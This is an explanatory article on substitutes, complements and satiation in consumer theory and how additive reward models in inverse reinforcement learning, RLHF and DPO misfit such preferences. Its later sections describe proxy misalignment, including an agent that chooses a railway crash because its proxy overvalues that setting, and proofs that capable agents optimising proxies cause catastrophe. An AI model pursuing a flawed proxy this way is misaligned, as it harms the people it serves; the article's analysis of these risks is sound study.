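# Substitutes, complements and satiation in how AI systems model human preferences

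## What are substitutes, complements and satiation, and what does additive utility assume?

In the economic theory of consumer choice, two goods are complements when each makes the other worth more to a person, and substitutes when each makes the other worth less. A left shoe is nearly useless without the right one, while a second umbrella adds little to the first. Satiation is the point at which more of a good adds nothing or does harm, as a fifth coffee may. These ideas matter for artificial intelligence because many AI systems learn a numerical score for what people want, often by scoring items, moments or qualities separately and adding up the results. Adding is harmless if people value those things independently of one another, but often they don't.

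Peter Newman writes in The New Palgrave (1987), a dictionary of economics, that tea and coffee are roughly substitutes and bacon and eggs roughly complements, but that economists have too many ways to define these terms exactly. Two of the definitions matter here, one based on utility and one on demand, and they can classify the same pair of goods differently.

### Utility over bundles

Suppose a person is ordering breakfast in a café that sells coffee, tea, sugar and boiled eggs. A bundle is a combination of goods that the person values as a whole, such as a coffee with an egg. The word also covers combinations of qualities in one thing, such as the accuracy and brevity of an answer. A utility function u gives each bundle a number, with higher numbers for bundles the person prefers. Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of a good, given what the person already has.

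Linear utility is the most restrictive model because it doesn't let the value of another item depend on what the person already has. For example, if u = 4c + 3t for c coffees and t teas, every coffee adds 4, including the ninth, no matter how many teas the person has. Someone with this utility and a fixed budget would spend all of it on whichever drink gave more utility per dollar, and would switch completely to the other if prices changed enough.

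Additive utility is less restrictive than linear utility. It gives each good its own function, so u = f(c) + g(t), where c and t are the quantities of coffee and tea. The function f can flatten out or even decrease, so the ninth coffee can be worth less than the first, but the amount of tea does not affect how much utility a coffee adds. Non-additive utility removes this restriction, so u can depend on the combination of goods in any way. For example, the utility of shoes might be the smaller of the number of left shoes and the number of right shoes, which cannot be written as a function of left shoes plus a function of right shoes.

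The interaction term Γ (gamma) measures the departure from additivity. For goods A and B,

Γ = u(A and B) − u(A) − u(B) + u(neither).

Gentzkow (2006), in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, arranged the same four numbers as a difference of differences: what A adds when the person has B, minus what A adds when they don't. With some invented numbers for breakfast:

| Pair | Neither | Coffee alone | Other good alone | Both | What coffee adds to the other good | Γ |
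|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and sugar | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | +2 |
| Coffee and egg | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Coffee and tea | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | −2 |

Coffee on its own is worth 4 in every row. Adding it to sugar raises utility by 6, adding it to the egg by 4, and adding it to tea by 2. On the utility-based definition, coffee and sugar are therefore complements, coffee and egg are independent, and coffee and tea are substitutes.

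An additive function always gives Γ = 0, however curved its parts, because all the terms in (f(1) + g(1)) − (f(1) + g(0)) − (f(0) + g(1)) + (f(0) + g(0)) cancel. An additive model can therefore fit the coffee and egg row exactly, but it cannot fit the other two rows.

### Diminishing returns, satiation and substitution

Suppose a person gets total utility of 4, 6, 7, 7 and 5 from drinking one, two, three, four and five coffees in a morning. The successive cups then add 4, 2, 1, 0 and −2. This pattern, in which each unit adds less than the one before, is called diminishing returns. The person reaches satiation at the fourth cup, which adds nothing, and the fifth makes them worse off.

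A good can have diminishing returns without ever reaching satiation. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, use bread to illustrate a standard set of conditions on utility functions. More bread always gives more utility, but each extra piece adds less than the last, and the added utility approaches zero only as the quantity goes to infinity. The logarithm behaves this way, so it describes coffee poorly, because the fiftieth cup would still count as a small improvement.

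Additive utility can represent diminishing returns and satiation because each concerns one good at a time. It can't represent substitution, where having tea lowers the value of coffee. Linear utility can't represent any of the three.

However, the line between them depends on what counts as a good. Gentzkow describes a demand model by the economist Chan in which products are bundles of characteristics. A bottle of Diet Coke and a bottle of Diet Pepsi together contain two units of "cola", two units of "diet", and one unit each of "Coke" and "Pepsi". Utility has diminishing returns in the total of each characteristic, so the second bottle adds less than it would alone, and Γ is negative. The same could hold for coffee and tea at breakfast if both count largely as caffeine. A model that is additive over characteristics may be far from additive over products, so anyone who claims that a preference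 is additive needs to say what it is additive over.

### Why economists define the terms by prices

Edgeworth and Pareto gave the utility-based definition its exact form, which depends on whether more of one good raises or lowers the marginal utility of the other. For very small steps, this is the sign of Γ. Economists now mostly use a definition based on behaviour. Suppose the price of tea rises and a person gets just enough extra income to stay as well off as before. Tea and coffee are substitutes if the person then buys more coffee, and complements if they buy less.

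The extra income offsets the loss of purchasing power caused by the price rise. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya point out in *On Behavioral Complementarity and Its Implications* that, without this compensation, a higher price for A can raise purchases of B while a higher price for B lowers purchases of A, which would make the pair substitutes in one direction and complements in the other. Compensation removes the asymmetry. Introductory textbooks still usually teach the uncompensated version, and *Revisiting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes* (2024) uses the usual labels for it, "gross" complements and "gross" substitutes.

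Economists moved away from utility because choices show only a ranking. Hicks and Allen (1934) give a numerical example in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*. If someone has five positions in order of preference, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 describe their behaviour no better than 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, because any increasing function of utility predicts the same choices.

A transformation that preserves the order of the scores can still change Γ. In the coffee and tea row, the four bundles score 0, 3, 4 and 5, and Γ is −2. Squaring the scores gives 0, 9, 16 and 25, so Γ becomes 25 − 16 − 9 + 0 = 0. Cubing the original scores instead gives Γ = 125 − 64 − 27 + 0 = 34. Tea and coffee go from substitutes to independent goods to complements, although the person's ranking of the bundles has not changed.

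The general formula is in Hicks and Allen (1934), *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II*. Let φ(x, y) be a utility function, F any increasing function, and let subscripts stand for derivatives. Then the cross-derivative of the relabelled utility F(φ) is

F′(φ)·φxy + F″(φ)·φx·φy.

The term with F′ keeps the sign of the original cross-derivative φxy. The term with F″ depends on how F bends, which is arbitrary, and it can outweigh the first. For example, φ = xy has a cross-derivative of 1, so x and y look like complements. If F is the logarithm, the cross-derivative becomes 1/(xy) − (1/(xy)²)·xy = 0, because log(xy) = log x + log y is additive. In whole steps, going from one unit of each good to two, Γ is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 for xy and log 4 − log 2 − log 2 + log 1 = 0 for its logarithm.

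So we can't tell from this person's ranking alone whether Γ is zero, because more than one utility function represents the same ranking. We can only ask whether some relabelling of the utility is additive. Such a relabelling exists for xy but not for pairs of shoes.

*Supermodularity is not Falsifiable* (Chambers and Echenique, 2006) proved that if a person always strictly prefers more, then over any finite set of bundles some relabelling makes Γ zero or positive everywhere. It also proved that a finite record of purchases at different prices can contradict the claim that all goods are complements in the utility sense only if no utility function fits the purchases. This is much stronger than Hicks and Allen's argument, which covered only small steps from a given point.

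There are exceptions, and they matter for satiation. Chambers and Echenique give the case where either good alone is exactly as good as both together, as a second umbrella might be. Any relabelling has to keep those three bundles level with one another and above having neither, so Γ stays negative. Γ also keeps its sign in the coffee and sugar row. Sugar alone is worth the same as nothing, so Γ reduces to u(both) − u(coffee), which is positive on every scale. A ranking of only four bundles shows when a good adds nothing to a bundle, because the bundles with and without it tie, but it doesn't show when a good merely adds less.

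### Fixing the scale

Γ becomes meaningful again once there is a reason to prefer one scale of utility over the others. Multiplying utility by a positive constant or adding a constant to it never changes the sign of Γ, but a nonlinear rescaling can. Biswas argued in *A Note on Complementarity Over Time* that anyone who plans over time has to choose a scale anyway, because nonlinear rescaling changes the best plan. In the paper's example, the goods are meals at different hours, and a guest expects a big dinner, so he eats a heavier breakfast and a lighter lunch.

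Paul Samuelson returned to the problem in 1974, in an essay marking forty years since Hicks and Allen. According to Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, he proposed defining complementarity on one particular scale. The scale could be money, meaning the income a person would need at given prices to be as well off as they are with the bundle, or it could be the one economists recover from choices between gambles.

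Gentzkow also used money, assuming that every dollar not spent on the two goods brings the same utility. If there are only two goods and each person buys at most one unit of each, the definitions then agree. The goods are complements in demand if Γ is positive, independent if it is zero and substitutes if it is negative. The proof works by tracking the people who change their choice when the price of B rises slightly.

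- When Γ = 0, some buyers of both goods drop B and keep A, and some buyers of B alone now buy nothing. Demand for A does not move.
- When Γ is positive, there are also people who wanted the pair or nothing. They give up both, and demand for A falls.
- When Γ is negative, there are people wavering between A alone and B alone. They switch, and demand for A rises.

*Testing and Identifying Substitution and Complementarity Patterns* (2023) proves the same link between the sign of Γ and the price response in a model that follows the same consumers over repeated choices. Γ is harder to estimate from real purchases, because people who like each good on its own will also buy both.

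The agreement depends on the setting. Samuelson's example was coffee, tea and sugar. Suppose people take sugar in both drinks, but more of it in coffee. If tea gets cheaper, they replace some coffee with tea and so buy less sugar. Tea and sugar then look like substitutes when judged by prices, even though people consume them together.

Additive utility also doesn't make goods unrelated in demand. In Gentzkow's model, goods are independent in demand at Γ = 0 because each additional dollar left over has the same value. When a budget binds and every good has diminishing returns, spending more on one good leaves less for the others, even if the goods are independent in preference. Hicks and Allen showed that with three such goods, every pair are substitutes if people don't buy less of any of them as they grow richer. An additive model therefore implies a specific pattern of demand, which economists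 later found to be inconsistent with household spending.

### Reward learners and their scores

A reward learner is any system that infers a numerical score for outcomes from human choices, ratings or behaviour. A recommender that predicts which films a viewer will pick contains one, as does a program that infers a driver's aims from recordings of their driving (inverse reinforcement learning).

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use a kind of reward learner called a reward model. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a neural network learns to give scores that predict their choices. The reward model scores each response as a whole, though developers may train separate reward models for separate qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

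Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train language models. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe three stages. Developers fine-tune a language model on human-annotated text, train one or more reward models on human comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly, with a penalty for changing too much from the fine-tuned version. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what people value.

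The Bradley–Terry model is a common way to connect scores with comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers option A to option B depend only on the difference between their scores, through a logistic curve:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%.

This affects Γ because the model uses how often people prefer one option as well as which one they usually prefer. With the café scores of 4 for coffee and 3 for tea, people should choose coffee about 73% of the time. Squaring the scores keeps the ranking but raises the prediction to 99.9%, which a modest number of real choices would refute. The choice rates therefore fix the scores up to an added constant, which cancels out of Γ. As a result, a reward learner that fits Bradley–Terry scores to whole bundles gets a definite sign for the interaction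 between coffee and tea. But that sign depends on the assumption that choice rates follow a logistic curve in the difference between scores. If they follow a different curve, the fitted scores are distorted, which can change the sign of Γ.

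## Where do AI systems assume that values add up?

AI systems can add up values across the features of a situation, the steps of a task or separate items. Each kind of addition rules out different preferences, and a system can use one without using the others.

### Weighted sums of features

Early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000 and by Pieter Abbeel and Ng in 2004, made it manageable to infer a reward from behaviour by writing the reward as a weighted sum,

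r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ (phi) is a measured feature of the situation and each w is a weight for the program to learn.

AI systems assume that values add up when they model reward as a weighted sum of features, which is linear utility with features in place of goods. For example, *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) simulates a robot crossing a grid on which each square has a lava value between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the lava value, a marker for the goal and a fixed penalty per step, so a lava value of 1 lowers the reward exactly twice as much as a value of 0.5. This works in a simulation because its designers chose the true reward, but real preferences may not have this form.

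Suppose a driver rates driving slowly with a wide gap to the car ahead at 0, driving fast with a wide gap at 2, driving slowly with a narrow gap at −1, and driving fast with a narrow gap at −10. Then Γ = −10 − 2 + 1 + 0 = −11. A learner that sets its weights from the first three cases gets 2 for speed and −1 for closeness. It adds these to give driving fast with a narrow gap a score of 1, which is higher than the 0 for driving slowly with a wide gap.

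An engineer can fix this by adding a feature that equals 1 only when the car is both fast and close, with a weight of −11. The reward is still a weighted sum, but it is no longer additive in speed and closeness. As with the bottles of Diet Coke and Diet Pepsi, whether utility is additive depends on the variables used to describe the options. Choosing which combinations to include is harder, because 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

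### Sums over time

A reinforcement learning agent usually maximises its return, which adds up the rewards from every step of a task:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s is the state, which is the agent's description of the current situation, and a is the agent's action. The discount factor γ (unrelated to Γ) is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action, as R does here.

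Suppose someone's first three cups of tea in an afternoon are worth 3, 1 and −1 to them. A learner is given only the number of cups and their total value, 3. If the learner's state doesn't record how many cups came before, it must assign every cup the same reward, so it infers +1 per cup. The table extends this to five cups, each worth 2 less than the one before, and leaves out discounting.

| Cups | True worth of this cup | True total | Total the learner predicts |
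|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | −5 | −5 | 5 |

Two cups are best, but an agent with the learned reward never stops pouring, and more data would not help. If the learner also saw the totals for one cup and for two, the least-squares fit would be about 1.43 per cup, and the agent would still pour forever. No single reward for pouring makes the agent pour twice and then stop, because it never stops if the reward is positive and never starts if the reward is negative.

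Adding the number of cups already drunk to the state fixes this problem. The reward for pouring is then 3 after no cups, 1 after one cup and −1 after two, so the agent stops at two. The rewards still add up over time. Without discounting, this method can represent any utility function over bundles. The reward for each step is the utility of everything the person has after it, minus the utility of what they had before it. When the agent adds up these differences, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility gained from start to finish. The method can also represent complements, since the reward for a right shoe can depend on whether the person already has the left one.

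The learner now has to estimate a separate reward for each cup. A single record of three cups with a total reward of 3 is consistent with either 1, 1 and 1 or 3, 1 and −1. The designer also has to know what to count and when to restart the count.

The biggest drawback is the number of states. A café that tracks up to four units of each of 20 items needs 5²⁰ states, or about 95 trillion. More generally, *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding all past states to the current one makes the number of states grow exponentially.

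### What Markov rewards cannot express

Several formal results describe what a reward misses when the state leaves out relevant history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in several ways, including as a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The paper proves that for some tasks of this kind, no Markov reward makes the acceptable policies the best ones. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The acceptable policies are to always go left, always go right, always go up or always go down, but no Markov reward makes exactly these four policies better than all others.

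Another of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. A person might have this preference about meals, wanting fish at lunch and meat at dinner or the other way round. If the reward at dinner ignores what the person had for lunch, each plan is worth f(lunch) + g(dinner). The two varied plans then have a combined value of

f(fish) + g(meat) + f(meat) + g(fish),

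which is also the combined value of eating fish twice and eating meat twice. So the varied plans can't both beat the repetitive ones. If both varied plans are optimal, all four plans are. This is the same cancellation that makes Γ zero for every additive function.

Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random tasks may not resemble the tasks people care about, so we can't infer from these results how often the problem arises in practice.

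*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that these limits apply to rewards that use the same states as the environment. A larger state can remove them. For example, if the state at dinner includes what the person had for lunch, a Markov reward can favour variety.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, required the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, because training in a complex environment often ends with a policy that isn't the best. Suppose an agent collects shoes, with one reward for left shoes and another for right shoes. They proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by their expected totals of these two rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the totals. Someone who wants pairs would rank policies by the smaller total, and no Markov reward gives that ranking unless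 one total is never larger than the other under any policy. An agent with three left shoes and one right shoe should look for a right shoe, but if the reward ignores what the agent has already collected, the shortage doesn't make a right shoe worth more.

They also proved a result about any two Markov rewards that rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. So if a reward counts dollars earned, no other Markov reward has a return equal to the logarithm of that total. This rules out the usual explanation, based on diminishing returns, for why most people would prefer a certain $900,000 to a 50% chance of $2 million. Hicks and Allen described a freedom to relabel utility that an agent adding Markov rewards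 over time therefore lacks.

An exception is when each state can follow only one history, because you can then tell the past from the state. But Skalse and Abate object that designing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would stop working in a different one. They add that most reward-learning algorithms fit Markov rewards, and so start from a wrong model whenever Markov rewards can't express people's preferences. They leave open how much worse an agent does as a result.

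### Rewards with diminishing returns built in

Prajapat and colleagues took a different approach and replaced the sum over time with a function F of the whole set of states the agent visits. They required F to be submodular, which means that an item adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it:

F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B) if B contains A and v is not in B.

This assumption rules out a positive Γ for any two items. It allows substitutes and diminishing returns, but not complements such as a left and a right shoe. They also assumed that an extra item never lowers the total, so F can represent a cup of tea that adds nothing, but not a third cup that lowers the total by 1. In one of their examples, an agent collects items from several groups and earns nothing for items beyond a group's quota.

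The greater flexibility makes planning harder. They proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible result on every such problem, even when actions have predictable effects. Their algorithm, SUBPO, credits each action with the marginal gains that follow it. It guarantees about 63% of the optimum in some restricted environments, and it did well in experiments, including one that planned a drone's route over gorilla nests. Two years later, *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) still described additive rewards as the predominant assumption in reinforcement learning and reported very little work on submodular ones.

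### Comparing clips of behaviour

In many reward-learning methods, people compare two short clips of behaviour, such as a few moves by a simulated vehicle. The usual model adds up the rewards within each clip and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people also care about where a clip begins and ends.

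In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash. The other shows a car that was about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The sum of rewards favours the first clip, because nothing bad has happened yet. They propose using regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable effects,

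regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the highest return available from a state. With some invented numbers:

| Clip | V(start) | Sum of rewards | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 10 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| Escapes with a scrape | 9 | −1 | 10 | 0 |

The summed-reward model predicts that people choose the car heading for the wall about 73% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they almost always choose the escape.

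Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited online. They taught each person the rules of a delivery game in which a van earns 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and loses a small amount on most moves. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted these better, with an average error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the person's actual choice. The improvement is modest and comes from one game whose rewards the subjects had learned in advance. With enough comparisons, both models led to nearly optimal driving, but the regret model did so more often when data were scarce.

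Another weakness of summed reward is that comparing clips of equal length can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step, because the constant cancels. Yet that constant can reverse the best behaviour. If a van loses 1 per step until it arrives, it should hurry to its destination. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns that loss into a gain of 1, and the van should then never arrive.

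The regret model fixes this problem, but it is still additive over time. A clip's regret is the sum of its shortfalls at each step, and the underlying reward is still Markov. If the state doesn't include how many cups of tea someone has drunk, the regret model also treats the third cup the same as the first.

### Scores for whole responses

Reward models for language models usually do not sum rewards over time. Knox and colleagues note that in the best-known applications, each comparison covers a single step, which is a complete response. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical reward model. Its final layer takes a weighted sum, but a neural network computes the quantities in that sum from the entire prompt and response.

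A neural reward model that takes a whole response as input can represent interactions between the response's qualities. For example, it can give a high score to a claim with a supporting source, a low score to either alone, and nothing extra for citing the same source twice. A given trained reward model may or may not have learned such interactions.

In these systems, the assumption that values add up comes from how developers combine and optimise the scores. Developers who train several reward models may add the models' scores together. RLHF also maximises the expected score, which is the sum of each response's score multiplied by its probability. This sum does not reward variety. If a user asks for a café name five times, five near-copies of one good suggestion get the same total as five different suggestions with the same individual scores. Similarly, recommenders that score items one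 by one rate a page of similar films as highly as a varied page whose films have the same individual scores.

### Red buses and blue buses

Reward learners also need a model of how people choose between more than two options. The usual choice is the logit model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists. The probability of choosing A is

P(A) = e^r(A) / (the sum of e^r over all the options).

Bierlaire, in *Nested logit models*, uses a standard example to show how the logit model can go wrong. A commuter can travel by car or by bus, and both take equally long, so the model gives each a probability of 1/2. If some buses are red and others blue, and the model lists them as separate options, all three options have the same score and each gets 1/3. Listing the buses by colour has lowered the predicted share of car trips from 1/2 to 1/3.

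The cause is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the property that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever else is available. In the logit model this ratio is e^(r(A) − r(B)), which doesn't depend on any other option. Luce derived the logit formula from this property in 1959, according to *Logit* (Train, 2010). Under IIA, a new option must draw from all existing options in proportion to their shares. But a blue bus is an almost perfect substitute for a red one, so it should draw passengers from the red bus and leave the car's share unchanged. A nested logit model achieves this by grouping the buses, giving 1/2 to the car and 1/4 to each colour of bus.

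The same problem affects systems that learn from behaviour. Many of them assume Boltzmann rationality, which applies the logit formula to possible actions or routes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that this model also has the IIA property. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of a person who can pass on the left or the right, with one route on each side and both equally good. If the model lists two more routes on the right that are similar to the existing one, the predicted chance of going left falls from 50% to 25%.

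Xu and colleagues showed that assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can mislead a reward model even when it reads whole responses. They used one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with concise answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. Another copy of GPT-4 simulated the annotators and chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. When the reward model was trained on pairs of answers, it picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When it was trained on sets of one concise answer and three informative ones, it did so in less than 50%.

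If three informative answers split 70% of the choices evenly, each gets about 23%, while the concise answer gets 30%. A logit model then has to give the concise answer a higher score, although most of the simulated annotators preferred an informative one.

This experiment used one question and no human annotators. Xu and colleagues also say the flaw is not pronounced in the most common approach, which learns a reward model from pairs. But it can still appear with pairs in inclusive learning, which trains a language model to give responses in proportion to how many people prefer them. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer an idea that has 100. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the trained model expresses the more popular idea only about 13% of the time, because the method treats each wording as a separate option.

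## What does an additive learner infer when real preferences are not additive?

An additive learner still gives each good a value when the goods interact. That value is an average over the situations in the data, so it can change when the situations change, even if the person's preferences stay the same.

### Complements and the context of the data

Let x be 1 if a person has one good and 0 if they don't, let y do the same for a second good, and suppose their utility is

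u = αx + βy + Γxy.

The first good adds α on its own and α + Γ alongside the second. An additive learner has only a constant and two weights with which to describe this. Suppose it chooses them to minimise squared error, on data where x and y are independent, with x = 1 a fraction q of the time and y = 1 a fraction p of the time. The product xy can be rewritten as

xy = px + qy − pq + (x − q)(y − p).

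The last term averages zero and is uncorrelated with both x and y, so the learner can't fit any of it. The learner fits the remaining terms and gives x the weight α + Γp, where p is the probability that y is present.

With α = 1 and Γ = 2, the good is worth 1 alone and 3 with its complement. For this same utility function, the additive learner infers a value of 1.2 if the complement is present 10% of the time and 2.8 if it is present 90% of the time.

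Suppose the good costs 2. A learner trained where the complement is common values the good at 2.8 and always buys it. If the complement then becomes rare, the good is worth only 1.2 on average, and the person loses an average of 0.8 per purchase. A learner trained where the complement is rare never buys the good, and so misses a gain of 1 whenever the complement is present. More data from the original setting wouldn't help either learner, because each has already found the correct average for that setting.

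Even the sign of an inferred weight can depend on which situations the learner observes. The driver in the previous section gains 2 from speed when the gap ahead is wide and loses 9 when it is narrow, so an additive learner gives speed a weight of 2 − 11p, where p is the share of narrow gaps. The weight is 0.9 if 10% of the gaps are narrow and −0.2 if 20% are. Recordings of the same driver on a quiet road and a busy one could therefore produce weights with opposite signs.

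Survey researchers have the same problem. In conjoint analysis, people choose between profiles with random attributes, and researchers report the average effect of each attribute. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai show that this average depends on the mix of other attributes whenever they interact with the one being studied. In 88% of the political science articles they reviewed, every combination of attributes was equally likely.

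De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed a survey by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of imaginary candidates. Being female lowered support for congressional candidates by 0.09 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But two thirds of the imaginary Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of 296 real Republican legislators. When the profiles were weighted to match the real Congress, being female was a disadvantage for Republicans and an advantage for Democrats. For presidential candidates, gender interacted little with the other attributes, and the weighting made little difference.

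### When goods appear together

The formula α + Γp requires x and y to be independent, but people often own complements together. Suppose half of people have the second good, and 90% of them also have the first, compared with 50% of everyone else. With α = 1 and Γ = 2, the learner gives the first good a weight of about 1.5, instead of the 2 it would give if ownership were independent. The learner estimates what the first good adds by comparing people with and without it. Few people have the second good but lack the first, so the estimate depends mostly on people without the second good, for whom the first adds less.

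Correlation also makes the weights less reliable when the true reward really is additive. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers responses that vary in two qualities, such as truthfulness and instruction-following. When one response is better on both, the comparison gives little information about their relative weights. If the qualities are normally distributed, half of all comparisons involve a trade-off when the correlation is zero, but only about 14% do when it is 0.9, so a few unusual comparisons can move the weights a lot.

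A similar error affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that if the language model can't express the true reward, DPO finds the closest reward the model can express, and which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

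In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the language model has a single parameter. Small changes to that parameter can raise the first response's score only by lowering the second's by the same amount, while the third's stays at 0. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, the best fit matches the gap of 1 between their rewards, giving scores of about 1, −1 and 0. The best response, the second, then has the lowest score, and training lowers the average true reward. This happens even with unlimited data from people who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The restriction here comes from the language model's parameters rather than from additive utility, but in both cases the learned values depend on which situations are common in the data.

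### Diminishing returns and extreme choices

Suppose a person has ten units to split between two goods, with a units of the first, b units of the second and a true utility of

6·ln(1 + a) + 4·ln(1 + b).

This utility is additive, so a learner that fits a separate curve to each good could learn it correctly, but a linear learner can't. If its data come from small quantities, the linear learner estimates that the first good adds about 6 per unit and the second about 4, so it scores a units of the first and b units of the second as 6a + 4b. Moving a unit from the second good to the first always raises this score by 2, so the learner puts all ten units in the first good.

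| a | b | Linear score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 17.9 |
| 6.2 | 3.8 | 52.4 | 18.1 |
| 7.3 | 2.7 | 54.6 | 17.9 |
| 9 | 1 | 58 | 16.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 14.4 |

The best split equalises the two marginal utilities, 6/(1 + a) and 4/(1 + b), so a = 6.2 and b = 3.8. The person then gets a utility of about 18.1. The linear learner's choice gives about 14.4, or 21% less. Even an equal split, which requires no knowledge of the person, gives 17.9.

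Maximizing a linear objective leads to extreme choices because the exchange rate between goods never changes. If a trade is worth making once, it is worth repeating until a good runs out or the trader reaches some other limit. When marginal utilities fall, each repetition is worth less, and further trades stop being worthwhile at some intermediate mix of goods.

Which extreme the learner chooses also depends on the data. If the data come from people who have about eight units of the first good and two of the second, the marginal utilities are about 0.67 and 1.33. A linear learner then puts everything in the second good, which gives the person a utility of only 9.6.

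### Why the loss can stay hidden

The linear score looks accurate on the small quantities it was fitted to. For a tenth of a unit of the first good, it predicts a utility of 0.6, and the true utility is 0.57. For ten units, it predicts 60, but the true utility is 14.4. Testing the score on more small quantities would not reveal this larger error.

Errors in an additive fit to complements can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose α = 1 and Γ = 2 again, with the first good present half the time and the second 90% of the time. The fit is off by 0.1 when the second good is present and by 0.9 when it is absent. The errors in a test on similar data would therefore be small in nine cases out of ten.

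*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a small disagreement about values leading to disaster. An AI agent controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. The railway's operators value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash if it has enough power to optimise.

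More generally, they prove that if there are finitely many outcomes and people consider none of them perfect, there is always such a proxy with only one wrong value. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so an agent could be right about 99.9999% of them and still choose a crash. The proof shows that a bad proxy could pass the test, but not how often training would produce one.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a related mechanism in RLHF, where the learned reward combines true acceptability with a spurious feature. If the two are correlated in the preference data, the reward predicts people's choices well. But if that correlation does not hold in deployment, optimising the reward can favour responses that have the feature without being acceptable. The paper includes a two-point example in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance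 rate.

The harm a proxy does therefore depends on how hard a system optimises it. In the table, moving from an equal split to 6.2 and 3.8 raises both the linear score and the true utility. After that the true utility falls, and beyond about 7.3 units of the first good the person is worse off than with an equal split. Similarly, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general result that a sufficiently capable agent will cause catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any amount of information, some proxy improves on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Experiments on reward models have found that true quality can rise and then fall as the score keeps rising.

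This is a reason to limit optimisation, and Cross and colleagues point to quantilizers, which choose from the higher-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. In the ten-unit problem, a split chosen at random from the half with the higher linear scores has an average true utility of about 17.4, compared with 14.4 for the top-scoring split.

### Proxies that leave something out

A score can also fail because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of L attributes, each of which a person would like more of. Every attribute uses up resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower limit. The designer gives a robot a proxy score that depends on fewer than L attributes, and the robot keeps adjusting the world to raise that score.

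The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's score ends up at its lower limit. Otherwise the robot could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise its score. This might be harmless if the lower limit is tolerable.

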